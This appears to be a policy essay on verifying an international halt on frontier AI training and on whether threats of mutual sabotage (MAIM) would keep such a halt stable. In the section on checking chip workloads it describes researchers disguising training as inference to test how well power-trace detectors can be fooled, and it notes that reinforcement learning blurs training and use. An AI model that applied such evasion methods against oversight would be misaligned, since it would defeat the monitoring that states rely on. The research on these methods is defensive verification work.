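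In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) prefer tracking chips to searching for secret buildings. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants an international halt. Few companies can make advanced AI chips or the equipment for them. TSMC of Taiwan dominates the packaging, three companies supply the memory, and only ASML of the Netherlands builds the most advanced lithography machines. Monitors could therefore follow each new chip from the factory to a declared site.

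The chips already sold are a bigger problem. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to an owner, but the sites it has located hold only 15% of the total. They estimate that something like a million chips are unaccounted for. That is about ten times as many as OpenAI used to train GPT-6 Astra, although they are probably spread among many owners.

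### Inspectors, staff and network limits

As soon as a state let inspectors in, they could count the chips and install cameras to make sure no one removed any. But they would need special tools to learn what the chips were computing, as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative notes.

MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would require owners to power down their chips whenever other checks can't give enough assurance. This would make a halt easy to verify, because inspectors can confirm that a machine is off, but it would also stop safety research and the use of existing models.

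A project's staff can reveal work that isn't visible from outside its buildings. The RAND working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent layers of verification. Three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. These layers need little new technology, but they work only if cheating requires many people and some of them are disloyal or bad at lying.

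A limit on network speed would let a data centre use models but make it hard to train them. Chips that train a model together have to repeatedly exchange updates to its weights. For a model with a trillion weights, one exchange at two bytes per weight is two terabytes, whereas a page of text is a few kilobytes. Scher and Thiergart give the example of groups of 128 chips with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. A group could answer users' questions but could not usefully join a large training run. Monitors would need physical access but not have to see any code. Better methods of training over slow connections would weaken the limit, and developers are working on them for ordinary commercial reasons.

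### Checking the work that chips do

In 2026, researchers tested several ways of telling AI training from use. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, recorded 930 five-second traces of the power drawn by a single Nvidia H200 chip, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier distinguished training, use and other work with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not seen. Training stood out mainly when the chip updated the model's weights.

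They then acted as a cheating operator and disguised training as use in four ways. A detector they had hardened against such tricks caught at least 99% of the training under three of the disguises, none of which it had seen before, but did less well against the fourth. A state would presumably choose the disguise that worked best, and would have the resources to look for others.

False alarms also matter, because a state that restarts after one ends the halt even though its rival was complying. If a classifier with 97% accuracy were equally accurate on permitted and prohibited work, a single check of 10,000 chips doing permitted work would wrongly flag about 300. Repeated checks would remove random errors, but not errors caused by an unusual kind of permitted work.

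*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (November 2026) is about a task closer to an inspector's, which is comparing a chip's electrical current with what the owner says the chip is doing. It cites a set of recordings in which periods of training are hidden in declared use. Finding them is a more realistic test than sorting pure examples, because a cheating state would mix forbidden work with permitted work.

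Monitors could also rerun a sample of the declared work to see whether the results matched. Devices called network taps would copy the data passing between chips, and a separate computer would repeat the calculation. Both states would have to trust that computer not to leak secrets, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a design on MIRI's website, tries to avoid the need for this trust by using repeated calculations and physical monitoring, so that neither side has to trust the other's digital equipment. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, the developer Amodo says that research on verification is already under way and that it would like many more teams to build their own designs. It also wants a red team, which would try to defeat the system, to publish its results even when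 they are negative.

These systems don't have to be perfect. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* sets the standard that cheating should be either very likely to be caught or "too small to be consequential". That can be enough because, under the formula above, a cheat that gains a tenth of a month each month would need 40 months to erase a four-month lead.

### Controls inside the chips

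Manufacturers could also build limits into the chips. With offline licensing, a chip would do a preset amount of work and then stop until it received a new licence code, so both sides could begin a halt by withholding the codes. A "fixed set" would let each chip communicate at full speed only with a small, permanent group of others. This would work like the network limit but be harder to remove.

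Flexible mechanisms would add a secure processor to each chip, inside a case that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. The processor could save snapshots of the chip's memory, compare them with the declared work and control which other chips the chip can communicate with. The rules could change without new hardware, so one design could serve several agreements. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) considers both building such processors into new chips and fitting them to old ones. A companion work, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), describes the possible uses as "rough sketches" that may not all be feasible.

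In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers proposed a more drastic plan, a "hardwired pause". Two of them, William Fithian and Wesley Holliday, explained it in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. Factories would stop making chips that can train new models and instead make "inference-only" chips, which can run existing models but are impractical for training. States would then phase out the training chips they already had. The group thinks such a halt could last a decade or more. Until the old chips were gone, however, each side would still have to monitor the other's. A state without training chips would also need far longer to restart if it caught its rival cheating.

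### How ready are these methods?

| Method | Published estimate | Source and date |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Reliable for sites above about 10 MW | Koopmanschap and Barten, July 2026 |
| Inspectors who count chips | Possible immediately, given access | Scher and Thiergart, November 2024 |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Little preparation needed; effectiveness unclear | Baker and colleagues, July 2025 |
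| Network limits | Minor changes to existing technology | Scher and Thiergart, November 2024 |
| One type of flexible mechanism, added to existing chips | Less than two years to design and test | Scher and Thiergart, November 2024 |
| Chip features, network taps and power sensors | A determined state could probably evade them until research advances | Baker and colleagues, July 2025 |

The two years that Scher and Thiergart estimated for the work ended in November 2026, but they were estimating how long it would take once somebody did it, not forecasting when it would be finished. On 1 December, David (in Somerville) (2026) wrote in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* that the technical tools still weren't ready. On this account, a treaty to stop training now would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites, and the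 data centres could restart later, once the tools were ready. David disclaims expertise and relied heavily on AI for the research, but the assessment fits the small scale of the 2026 tests.

Cryptography might one day let a state prove what it had trained without exposing its methods. It could use a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang note that recent studies describe such proofs as promising but impractical for the largest models. They add that there is still no technical way to verify training, so today's rules rely on companies' own reports.

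### How small could a forbidden project be?

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that monitors can keep control of known chips, by cutting the power if necessary, but will find it increasingly hard to detect hidden ones as projects shrink. They add that a state might manage to hide even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although one at the upper end of that range would be difficult to conceal. They say what size of site each method can find, but not how long finding it would take, which a leader would need to know to apply the condition above.

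Whether a hidden site matters depends on where an agreement sets its limit. Proposals ban training runs that use more than a set number of calculations, ranging from 10²⁴ in MIRI's draft to 10²⁷ in others. If an H100 does about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, a hidden site with 10,000 of them would break MIRI's limit in three days but would need about eight years to reach 10²⁷. A site with 100,000 would reach 10²⁷ in less than ten months. The looser limit gives monitors much more time but permits much more capable models.

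MIRI's draft deals with this by monitoring groups of chips as small as 16 H100s. At the same speed, 16 chips would take about five years to reach the lower limit. But monitors can't find a group that small from outside, so they would need to have tracked the chips since they left the factory.

The danger also increases as researchers find methods that need less computing power. A few people with a modest number of chips could look for such methods throughout a halt, and a breakout that used them would overtake the leader sooner. An agreement could ban the research, but satellites and power meters could not detect violations.

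Reinforcement learning makes it harder to tell whether a model is being trained or used. During this training, the model spends much of its time generating attempts at tasks, which looks like ordinary use at the chip level. It updates its weights only now and then, so monitors looking for updates would see fewer of them. Scher and Thiergart concentrate on the long first phase of training, but accept that future rules may have to cover later training and use.

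### MIRI's case for an "off switch"

MIRI's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) calls the equipment, laws and institutions needed to halt AI on demand an "Off Switch". It argues that governments should build one before they agree on whether to use it, because they should all want to be able to stop together if they ever decide to. MIRI expects they will have to stop, possibly for decades, because it thinks AI development on its present course will probably end in catastrophe.

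A government that rejects this forecast could still want the switch, because monitoring would also help against terrorists and give warning of a rival's progress. MIRI considers a US national project one of the most dangerous options, with a high risk of war and loss of control. But such a project would need the switch, because without it, halting at a safety gate would only mean that the US had decided to fall behind. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that the project's verification researchers work with other countries on standards.

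But the taps and sensors that could one day verify a halt would reveal something about each project from the day they were installed, so a state that planned to win the race would have good reason to refuse them. Baker and colleagues warn that verification could also concentrate information and power, so it would need its own safeguards.

### Would a superintelligence project stand out?

Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to stand out from civilian AI. They add that verification has succeeded in the past when a technology was distinguishable in this way and the economy did not depend on it. The scale of training supports their expectation. In Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, members of the hardwired-pause group write that going significantly beyond Astra would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years. Anyone cheating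 would have to convince the world for all that time that the chips were doing something else.

A data centre with hundreds of thousands of chips could have a plausible commercial explanation, however, because such sites also serve ordinary customers. OpenAI trained Astra, a model it intended to sell, at the Stargate data centre in Texas. The same training run could produce a company's next commercial model and be a step towards superintelligence, so inspectors could easily recognise the site and still misjudge its purpose. A state project would be easier to distinguish if it moved all such work into a few dedicated sites, which is one way centralisation would help a halt.

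Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, is sceptical for a different reason. He considers an agreement between the United States and China to declare and monitor every large training run. He accepts that data centres are visible and that their operators could keep useful records, but thinks solving one verification problem can make another worse. For example, better analysis of the records would catch more cheating but also reveal more secrets, giving each state more reason to limit access. Opponents at home could then use the remaining doubts to demand still more assurance.

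Daley points out that in 1963 each side's decision about how many nuclear inspections to accept was a political judgement about how much doubt it could tolerate. Monitoring an AI halt would require a similar judgement. He also warns that verification can't create a shared interest in restraint. A side that expected its lead to bring a lasting advantage would have little reason to accept monitoring, however well it worked.

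Katzke and Futerman are probably right about the largest projects, at least while training needs so many chips, but they are less likely to be right about a halted project that still uses its models.

### Why monitoring has to come first

A leader that waits for a safety gate to trigger before it starts work on monitoring will probably run out of time. In the earlier example, a six-month lead lasted 7.5 months. If a flexible mechanism took two years to design and test, the lead would be gone more than 16 months before it was ready. The two governments would also have to agree on access, which the test-ban negotiators failed to do in several years.

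Inspectors and switched-off chips could fill part of the gap, but only if the rival agreed to them, which a rival that is still racing has not done. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, 2025) argues that investing in verification now can change which agreements are politically possible later. Starting early would also let each side test the equipment for weaknesses while little depended on it.

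There are some signs of preparation. In November 2026 the Safe AI Forum published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which uses past cooperation to explore what the two countries could verify together. But their official dialogue covers testing practices and incident alerts, and neither government has announced any plan to monitor the other's training. If a safety gate triggered a halt under those conditions, the leader's lead would shrink by the full length of the halt.

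## Would threats of mutual sabotage keep a halt stable?

A state that halts without monitoring loses ground for as long as its rival continues. It could try to prevent this by threatening to sabotage the rival's project. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that anyone who races to superintelligence already faces such threats. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War stand-off in which neither superpower dared to launch a nuclear attack because the other could destroy it in return.

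### How MAIM is supposed to work

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a rival's superintelligence would threaten other states' survival whether or not the rival kept control of it, so those states would rather disable the project before it succeeds. They therefore expect an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence to provoke an attack, because satellites could easily find it and China would not wait for it to finish. They also dismiss voluntary halts. Under what they call a "moratorium strategy", states stop once a model crosses a danger threshold, which is roughly how a safety gate works. They object that armed forces want the very capabilities that would trigger the halt, and that each side would carry on for fear of the other's secret work. They expect states to break any treaty that is not backed by a threat of force.

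The threatened attacks would form a ladder, from least to most severe:

1. Espionage against the project and its staff.
2. Covert sabotage that slows the project or makes its models worse.
3. Open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply.
4. Physical attacks on the same targets.
5. Wider hostilities, including threats to things unrelated to AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary, but that both governments would have to work to keep the stand-off stable. In their view, both governments should know the escalation ladder, so that neither mistakes a limited attack for the start of a war, and should keep large stocks of AI chips away from terrorists and reckless regimes. They should build data centres far from cities and agree not to fortify them, much as the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences in 1972 so that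 each stayed vulnerable. They should also open their sites to inspection, so that neither attacks a data centre that only serves ordinary customers.

Staying vulnerable is a problem for a state that plans to halt, because its lead depends on keeping its weights safe from spies. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* lists forgoing the highest level of cybersecurity among the policies a supporter of MAIM might adopt. That would let rivals see what a project was doing, but it would also make its weights easier to steal.

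### Two tests of a threat

The first test is whether the target expects to lose more than it gains by continuing. Let G be what the target would gain by finishing its project, C what a successful attack would cost it, and k the chance that an attack comes and succeeds. G and C are both measured against halting, which counts as zero. Continuing is then worth (1 − k)G − kC, and the threat works if

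k > G/(G + C).

If G is 10 and C is 2, the chance of successful sabotage has to be above 83% to deter the target. If the threatener would also attack other parts of the economy, raising C to 30, the threshold falls to 25%. But if C is zero, even certain sabotage wouldn't deter the target, because it loses nothing by trying.

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND think C is close to zero. They say that halting "would entail essentially the same costs" as suffering an attack, since the state loses its programme either way (quoted in Hendrycks and Khoja, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, 2025). This is less true of a halt at a safety gate, because a halted project keeps its chips, which an attack could destroy. C is therefore above zero, though perhaps not by much if the attack only spoils a training run.

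The second test is whether the threatener would rather carry out the threat than let the target proceed. Let H be the harm it expects from the rival's success, b the chance that the rival really is about to succeed, and m the chance that an attack prevents it. Let w be the chance that the attack starts a war, and W the cost of that war. Attacking makes sense if

bmH > wW.

Suppose H is 40, W is 400 and m is 0.5. A threatener that is certain of its rival's intentions should then attack only if the risk of war is below 5%. If its intelligence suggests only a 50% chance that the rival is close, the limit falls to 2.5%. Nobody knows the real numbers. The United States faced a similar choice in the early 1960s when, according to Hendrycks and colleagues, it seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme. It held back, although it was far stronger than China, and China tested its first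 bomb in 1964.

A state that has halted may pass this second test more easily than one still racing. It stopped because it thought the next model could escape control, so it has reason to fear the rival's next model too. That fear is also easier to believe because the state gave up its own progress by halting.

Four problems weaken the threat on both tests.

| Problem | Why the target may continue | Why the threatener may hold back |
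|---|---|---|
| Uncertain red lines | It can advance in steps too small to provoke an attack | No single step seems worth a war |
| Late detection | It may finish before anyone notices | The rival's new system may be able to defeat or avenge the attack |
| Dispersed computing | The loss of one site would not stop it | It would have to attack many sites at once |
| Fear of war | It doubts that the threatener will act | It may prefer the risk of domination to the risk of nuclear war |

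Delaney, a researcher at the think tank IAPS, has put rough odds on the whole argument, assuming the United States is in the lead. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60% chance that Chinese attacks would delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down. Multiplied together, these give about 25%. They are one analyst's guesses, and he treats the three steps as largely independent. But he is not hostile to the idea, and a six-month delay is much shorter than most estimates of how long the safety work would take.

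### The critics, and the replies

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that make nuclear deterrence work and find none clearly present in MAIM. AI progress is gradual and partly hidden, whereas a missile launch is unmistakable, and the victim can trace and answer it. Nobody knows how well sabotage would work, either. The target could also deter the saboteur. They point out that the 2018 US nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so China might decide that sabotaging an American project was riskier than letting it reach superintelligence.

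Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this holds MAIM to the wrong standard. MAD depends on retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM depends on stopping a project before it finishes. So a saboteur doesn't need weapons that would survive a first strike, and the attack doesn't need to be traceable. They are right that an anonymous attack can delay a project, but a target that mistakes an attack for an ordinary training fault will not learn that halting would end the attacks.

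They also deny that red lines have to be precise. American generals have indicated that they might answer a devastating cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. That threat is vague, but it works, and no rival seems keen to find out exactly where the line is. However, Wildeford and Delaney expect the same threat to protect American data centres from sabotage, which is a problem for MAIM.

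The RAND critics doubt that either country could carry out the threat. According to Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, they argued that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. They also argued that intelligence would rarely be reliable enough to justify starting a war, and that a state that reached superintelligence before the attack could prevent it. They feared "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each side watching the other almost to the point of paranoia.

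Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a race to superintelligence would create most of these dangers anyway, and that clear escalation ladders and inspections would reduce them. They think sabotage is feasible because the largest data centres are hard to put underground and the supply chains for AI chips are so fragile that a powerful state could block them for months or years. They add that a threat can be useful even if the rival presses on, because the rival would have to divert money from research to defences and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. But this sets a much lower standard, because slowing a determined rival, though perhaps worthwhile, doesn't keep a halt in force.

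Mazarr now proposes nearly the opposite of MAIM. He expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, so that no single moment would justify an attack. The two countries would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and the United States would hide, disperse and harden its own. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also relies on resilience, partly to avoid disrupting American progress. Resilience would make an attack less tempting, but inspectors would find it much harder to check whether a hidden and dispersed project had halted.

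MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) accepts that states will respond if a rival builds superintelligence, but objects to where Hendrycks would draw the line. His example is a fleet of thousands of AI systems doing AI research without human help. MIRI thinks this is about as late as a state could react, since a project might go from there to a decisive weapon before anyone could respond. There may also be no clear moment when a project crosses the line, because AI takes over research gradually. Hendrycks and Khoja, answering MIRI's David Abecassis, say that most projections allow months or years between full automation and superintelligence, and that inspections could support earlier red lines. MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power. Outsiders can see these more easily, but such a line would also hold back some harmless uses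 of AI.

MIRI's other objection is about the kind of deterrence involved. Deterrence by denial convinces a state that its project will fail, while deterrence by punishment convinces it that even success would not be worth the retaliation. Denial is usually less likely to lead to war, but MIRI believes sabotage can only delay a project. In tabletop exercises, in which people play the parts of governments, its analyst often saw the United States and China sabotage each other's projects but had yet to see an attack halt development. He admits the sample is small. A state that wanted more than a delay would have to threaten punishment. That would raise C in the first test, making the target more cautious, but it would also raise w, the risk of war, in the second, making the threat harder to believe.

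In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that chips and data centres are an unreliable guide to a rival's progress, because better algorithms can matter just as much. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with a model that had needed far less computing power than they expected. Progress may also come in bursts that are over before spies can report them, and the work is spread across many laboratories. Spying could itself cause a crisis, since an agent who checks on a project can also steal its methods. Each side might then attack first because it fears that the other will attack by mistake.

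A comparison with 1949 supports Arnold. According to Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*, American and British aircraft caught radioactive particles from the first Soviet atomic test in paper filters, but some senior officials in Washington still refused to believe the Soviets had the bomb. Superintelligence would probably leave no such physical trace.

Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility makes war more likely, but say this is true of any race to superintelligence. This is a fair defence of MAIM during a race, but a less convincing one during a halt, when a mistaken attack would hit a state that had already done what its rival wanted.

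### What sabotage did to Iran's nuclear programme

Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to the American effort to hold back Iran's nuclear programme. The attacks on that programme are probably the best evidence of how long sabotage can delay a determined state.

Stuxnet, a computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel, damaged uranium-enrichment centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant in about 2009 and 2010. MIRI says the worm probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. Obama administration officials estimated that the wider sabotage campaign had set Iran back by 18 months to two years. Other experts were more sceptical because Iran replaced the broken machines and its output recovered.

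In June 2025, Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's main nuclear sites. An early assessment by the Pentagon's intelligence agency put the delay at a few months, but in July the Pentagon said it was one to two years. Rafael Grossi, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, said Iran could be enriching uranium again within months. Even for open bombing by two much stronger air forces, the estimated delays were similar to those for a computer worm.

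Delays of this length could still help a state that had halted. In the earlier example, a six-month lead lasted 7.5 months against a rival moving at 0.8 times the leader's former pace. If sabotage stopped the rival for six months, the lead would last 13.5 months. If it stopped the rival for two years, the lead would last 31.5 months. That would be long enough for Greenblatt's Plan B, which needs one to three years.

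However, an AI project might recover faster than Iran did. It can keep copies of its weights in several places, so it could lose a data centre without losing the model. Chips are harder to replace, especially for China, so the same attack would probably set China back further than the United States, unless China could also cut off America's supply of chips from Taiwan.

### Three situations in which a state might use the threat

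Suppose first that the United States has stopped at a safety gate and threatens to sabotage any Chinese project that goes further. The threat would help a little, because the United States would be asking China to do only what it has already done itself, and the two countries would have some months to talk before China catches up. But both would stop with the United States ahead, so Beijing could reasonably see the threat as an order to accept second place.

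Beijing might also doubt that Washington would risk a war over a Chinese model no better than America's. The threat becomes more believable as China prepares to pass the American level, but by then little time remains to act. If China had stopped instead, the same threat would favour China, because it would hold back the United States as it extended its lead.

Threats are more useful once both states have stopped and each wants to prevent a breakout. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, each state gets 7 if both stop, and a state that races alone gets 10. Suppose a state that breaks out gets only 3 if its rival discovers the project and disables it, and let k be the probability that this happens. The expected value of a breakout is then 10 − 7k, which is less than 7 when k is above about 0.43. If monitors have a 70% chance of finding the project in time and sabotage then has a 60%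 chance of working, k is 0.42, which is just too low to deter a breakout. Raising the chance of detection to 90% raises k to 0.54, which makes a breakout worth less than staying stopped.

Threats of mutual sabotage would help the laggard most. A state with no lead can't protect itself by restarting quickly, but it might be able to disable the leader's project. The leader would benefit too. If it had halted because its next model was dangerous, disabling a cheating rival's data centre might be safer than restarting its own project to keep up.

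In the third situation, one state has stopped, but its rival doesn't believe it and attacks. Here the threat does only harm. From outside, a halted project can look much like an active one. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance in any year that a halted state has secretly resumed scaling, and that the rival's intelligence agencies raise the alarm in 90% of those cases and in 10% of honest halts. True and false alarms would then be equally common (0.1 × 0.9 = 0.9 × 0.1), so if the rival attacked at every alarm, half of its attacks would hit a state that had kept its halt.

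The possibility of such mistakes also weakens the threat before any attack takes place. A threat gives a state a reason to stop only if stopping makes an attack less likely. If a project that continues has a 60% chance of being attacked and a halted one has a 40% chance, halting reduces the risk by only a third. The state might then prefer to continue and spend money on defences.

A mistaken attack on a state that has halted helps a rival that is still racing. The rival could claim to doubt the halt as an excuse to destroy the leader's advantage in computing power. The attacked state would lose chips it needed for safety research, and its leaders would face great pressure to resume scaling with whatever they had left.

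### Can sabotage replace verification?

Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that a state could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections instead of relying on spies alone. MIRI calls this circular because the state wants inspections to detect when its rival crosses a red line, but must already be able to detect that to threaten an attack over it. The state could threaten something unrelated to AI instead, but MIRI knows of no precedent for this and expects states to resist such blackmail.

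Espionage might get around the problem at first. Hendrycks and Khoja say that security at most AI companies is remarkably lax, so a capable government can already learn a good deal about them. But a state AGI project in sealed data centres would be much harder to spy on, and is also the kind most likely to make a rival consider sabotage.

Sabotage therefore depends on verification and can't replace it, because sabotage can stop a violation only after something else has detected it. Hendrycks and Khoja come close to saying this when they doubt that wary rivals would accept a voluntary halt without some way "to detect and deny violations". Delaney likewise thinks verification will decide whether a stand-off lasts for years or ends in a secret breakout.

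Carrying out sabotage can also destroy existing verification. After the bombing in June 2025 damaged its nuclear facilities, Iran suspended cooperation with the International Atomic Energy Agency, and the inspectors left. They could no longer account for about 440 kilograms of uranium that Iran had enriched close to weapons grade.

The threat of sabotage could be most useful as a reason to let inspectors in and keep them there. Hendrycks and Khoja expect fear of sabotage to push states towards inspections, because a state that can prove it has stopped is less likely to be attacked. Once inspections began, the two governments could also agree to treat expelling inspectors as a red line. Everyone would notice an expulsion at once, unlike a new level of capability. But an expulsion would not prove a breakout, since a state might expel inspectors because it had caught one stealing its weights.

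## What would a leader pay at home for ordering a halt?

Monitoring and threats might protect a halting state from its rival, but they would not protect the leader who ordered the halt from critics at home. If the halt prevents a disaster, critics can say that the danger was never real, since no disaster will have happened. If the rival catches up, everyone will see it, and the leader is the obvious person to blame.

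This can lead a president to continue even when the country would be better off stopping. Suppose a halt would cut the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 5% but raise the chance of losing the lead from 20% to 50%. Suppose also that a catastrophe would be a loss of 100 to the country and a lost lead a loss of 10. The country's expected loss is 12 if it continues (0.1 × 100 + 0.2 × 10) and 10 if it halts (0.05 × 100 + 0.5 × 10), so it should halt.

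The president's own losses may be different, because the catastrophe might come after the president has left office or leave no voters to punish anyone. If the president would lose only 25 from a catastrophe but still lose 10 from a lost lead, the president's expected loss is 4.5 from continuing and 6.25 from halting. With these invented numbers, a president who thinks only of politics will halt only if the president's loss from a catastrophe would be more than 60.

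Secrecy would make the problem worse, because the test results that justified the halt would probably be classified. President Eisenhower had similar trouble rebutting claims of a missile gap, since some of his best evidence came from secret spy flights.

### Why a hawk pays less

Hawks favour coercion or confrontation with foreign rivals, and doves favour cooperation and compromise. Richard Nixon had built his career on opposing communism, and his visit to China in 1972 gave rise to the saying that only Nixon could go to China. The usual reasoning, as Goldfien (2025) explains in *To Agree or Not to Agree*, is that voters know less than leaders about foreign affairs, so when a dove makes peace, they can't tell whether conditions are right or the leader simply likes making peace. A hawk would rather not cooperate, so when one makes peace, voters infer that there must be a good reason. The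 political scientist Kenneth Schultz adds that a hawk who makes peace moves towards the political centre, which may win votes.

Kreps, Saunders and Schultz, in *The Ratification Premium* (2018), turn this reasoning into a model of arms-control treaties. A politician's satisfaction with military spending is

(1 − m) + g × m/(m + n),

where m is the share of national resources that the state spends on its military and n is the rival's share. The first part is what remains for everything else. The second is the state's share of whatever the two countries are competing for, multiplied by g, which is higher for a hawk.

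Suppose both countries have signed a treaty to cut their spending, and the state now spends 20% and the rival 10%. The formula gives each kind of president an ideal level of spending, which depends on whether the rival complies.

| President | Ideal spending if the rival stays at 10% | Ideal spending if the rival cuts to 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk (g = 0.9) | 20% | about 16% |
| Dove (g = 0.4) | 10% | about 9% |

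The hawk wants to cut spending only if the rival will too, so senators can infer from a hawk's signature that the treaty is probably safe. They learn nothing from a dove's signature, because the dove wants to halve spending whether or not the rival does.

At a safety gate, a president would have to convince people the danger was real, because everybody would already know the rival was continuing. A president who had always wanted to slow AI down might halt on weak evidence, but one who had promised to win the race would presumably need strong evidence.

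*Hawks, Doves, and Peace* (Mattes and Weeks 2019) used survey experiments to test whether voters treat hawks more kindly than doves. Mattes and Weeks (2018) described one of these experiments for general readers. In April and May 2017, a representative sample of 1,200 US citizens read about an imaginary president in 2027, when relations with China were very tense and the Arctic was a flashpoint. The researchers randomly described the president as a hawk or a dove, and as a Democrat or a Republican. Half the respondents then read that he had withdrawn troops and cancelled military exercises in the Arctic, and the other half read that he had changed nothing.

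Restraint raised disapproval of a dovish president by 35 percentage points, but of a hawkish one by only 12. When respondents then learned that China had taken advantage of the United States, they punished both presidents, and the dove significantly more. When they learned that China had responded with friendship, they rewarded the hawk but still penalised the dove.

The experiment is useful here because it measures how Americans judge one-sided restraint towards China, including once China exploits it. But a halt is meant to protect Americans from their own AI, and cancelling exercises in the Arctic offers no similar protection from their own military. Respondents who had read about a model escaping its operators might have been more forgiving.

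### When a hawk's reputation doesn't help

A hawk may be unwilling to use the advantage. Kreps, Saunders and Schultz (2018) argue in *No, Trump can't count on a hawk's advantage in making peace* that only a hawk moderate enough to make concessions can benefit. Nixon, for example, had to accept Beijing's position that there was only one China. A president who thinks losing to China would be as bad as losing control of AI will not stop at a safety gate, however easily he could defend stopping.

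Polarisation also reduces the benefit. Large and lasting gains in popularity usually require support from the other party's voters, who may reject a policy simply because they dislike the president. Even the gains from popular successes fade quickly. The rise in President Obama's approval after American forces killed Osama bin Laden in 2011 lasted only a few weeks.

The hawkish reputation that helps a leader at home may be a handicap abroad. Goldfien cites two studies suggesting that foreign governments and publics find doves more attractive partners because doves seem sincerely committed to diplomacy. A president who had spent years promising to dominate AI could therefore find it easier to win Americans' support for a halt than to convince Beijing that it was sincere.

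### What support costs a dove

Kreps and colleagues argue that dovish presidents can also get arms-control treaties through the Senate, but have to make bigger concessions. Most senators know little about weapons, so they look for a colleague who knows more. Lawton Chiles, a Democratic senator, said of one treaty that it "hurts your head", so "you look around for somebody you can trust." The president can win that expert's endorsement, usually by agreeing to more military spending in areas that the treaty doesn't cover.

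Other senators can still learn from an expert's endorsement when they know the president won it with concessions. The expert has seen the evidence and would demand much larger concessions to support an unsafe treaty, so modest concessions suggest that the treaty is safe.

Kreps and colleagues compare two pairs of similar treaties.

| Treaty | President who signed it | What happened in the Senate | What the president gave |
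|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, part of SALT I, 1972 | Nixon, Republican | Approved 88–2 | Weapons spending that his administration wanted anyway |
| SALT II, 1979 | Carter, Democrat | No vote; Carter withdrew it | A rise of about 4% in the defence budget |
| Moscow Treaty, 2002 | George W. Bush, Republican | Approved unanimously | Little |
| New START, 2010 | Obama, Democrat | Approved 71–26 | A major modernisation of nuclear weapons |

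Four treaties are a small sample, and the world was more dangerous in 1979 than in 1972. But the pattern fits the model, and also suggests that polarisation has increased the political penalty. Democratic presidents concluded both the Limited Test Ban Treaty in 1963 and New START, but 76% of the Republican senators who voted supported the first and only 32% supported the second.

A president halting an AGI project would need experts of this kind, probably senior members of the intelligence and armed services committees, who could see the classified results. They might ask for better cyber defences, tighter chip controls, more conventional weapons, or new data centres so that the United States could restart quickly. The data centres would reassure senators, but Beijing could see them as preparation for a breakout.

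### What restraint cost Carter

Restraint hurt President Jimmy Carter politically several times. In June 1977 he cancelled the B-1 bomber and chose to arm older bombers with cruise missiles instead. His Secretary of State, Cyrus Vance, later called the decision "politically costly", because opponents treated it as evidence that Carter was "soft" on defence and practised "unilateral" arms control.

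Carter couldn't make his whole case in public because the government was secretly developing stealth aircraft, which radar can barely detect and which made the B-1 look less necessary. When Defense Secretary Harold Brown disclosed the work in August 1980, during the election campaign, Republicans accused the administration of giving away a military secret to win votes. A president who declassified the reasons for an AI halt could face the same accusation.

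In April 1978 Carter put off production of the neutron bomb, a small warhead meant to kill mainly by radiation and to be used against Soviet tanks in Europe. He said his final decision would depend on Soviet restraint. Critics at home called him weak, and Helmut Schmidt, the West German chancellor, was angry because he had risked his own standing to support the weapon. The Soviet Union kept deploying new missiles that could reach Western Europe. President Reagan revived the B-1 and ordered production of the neutron bomb in 1981.

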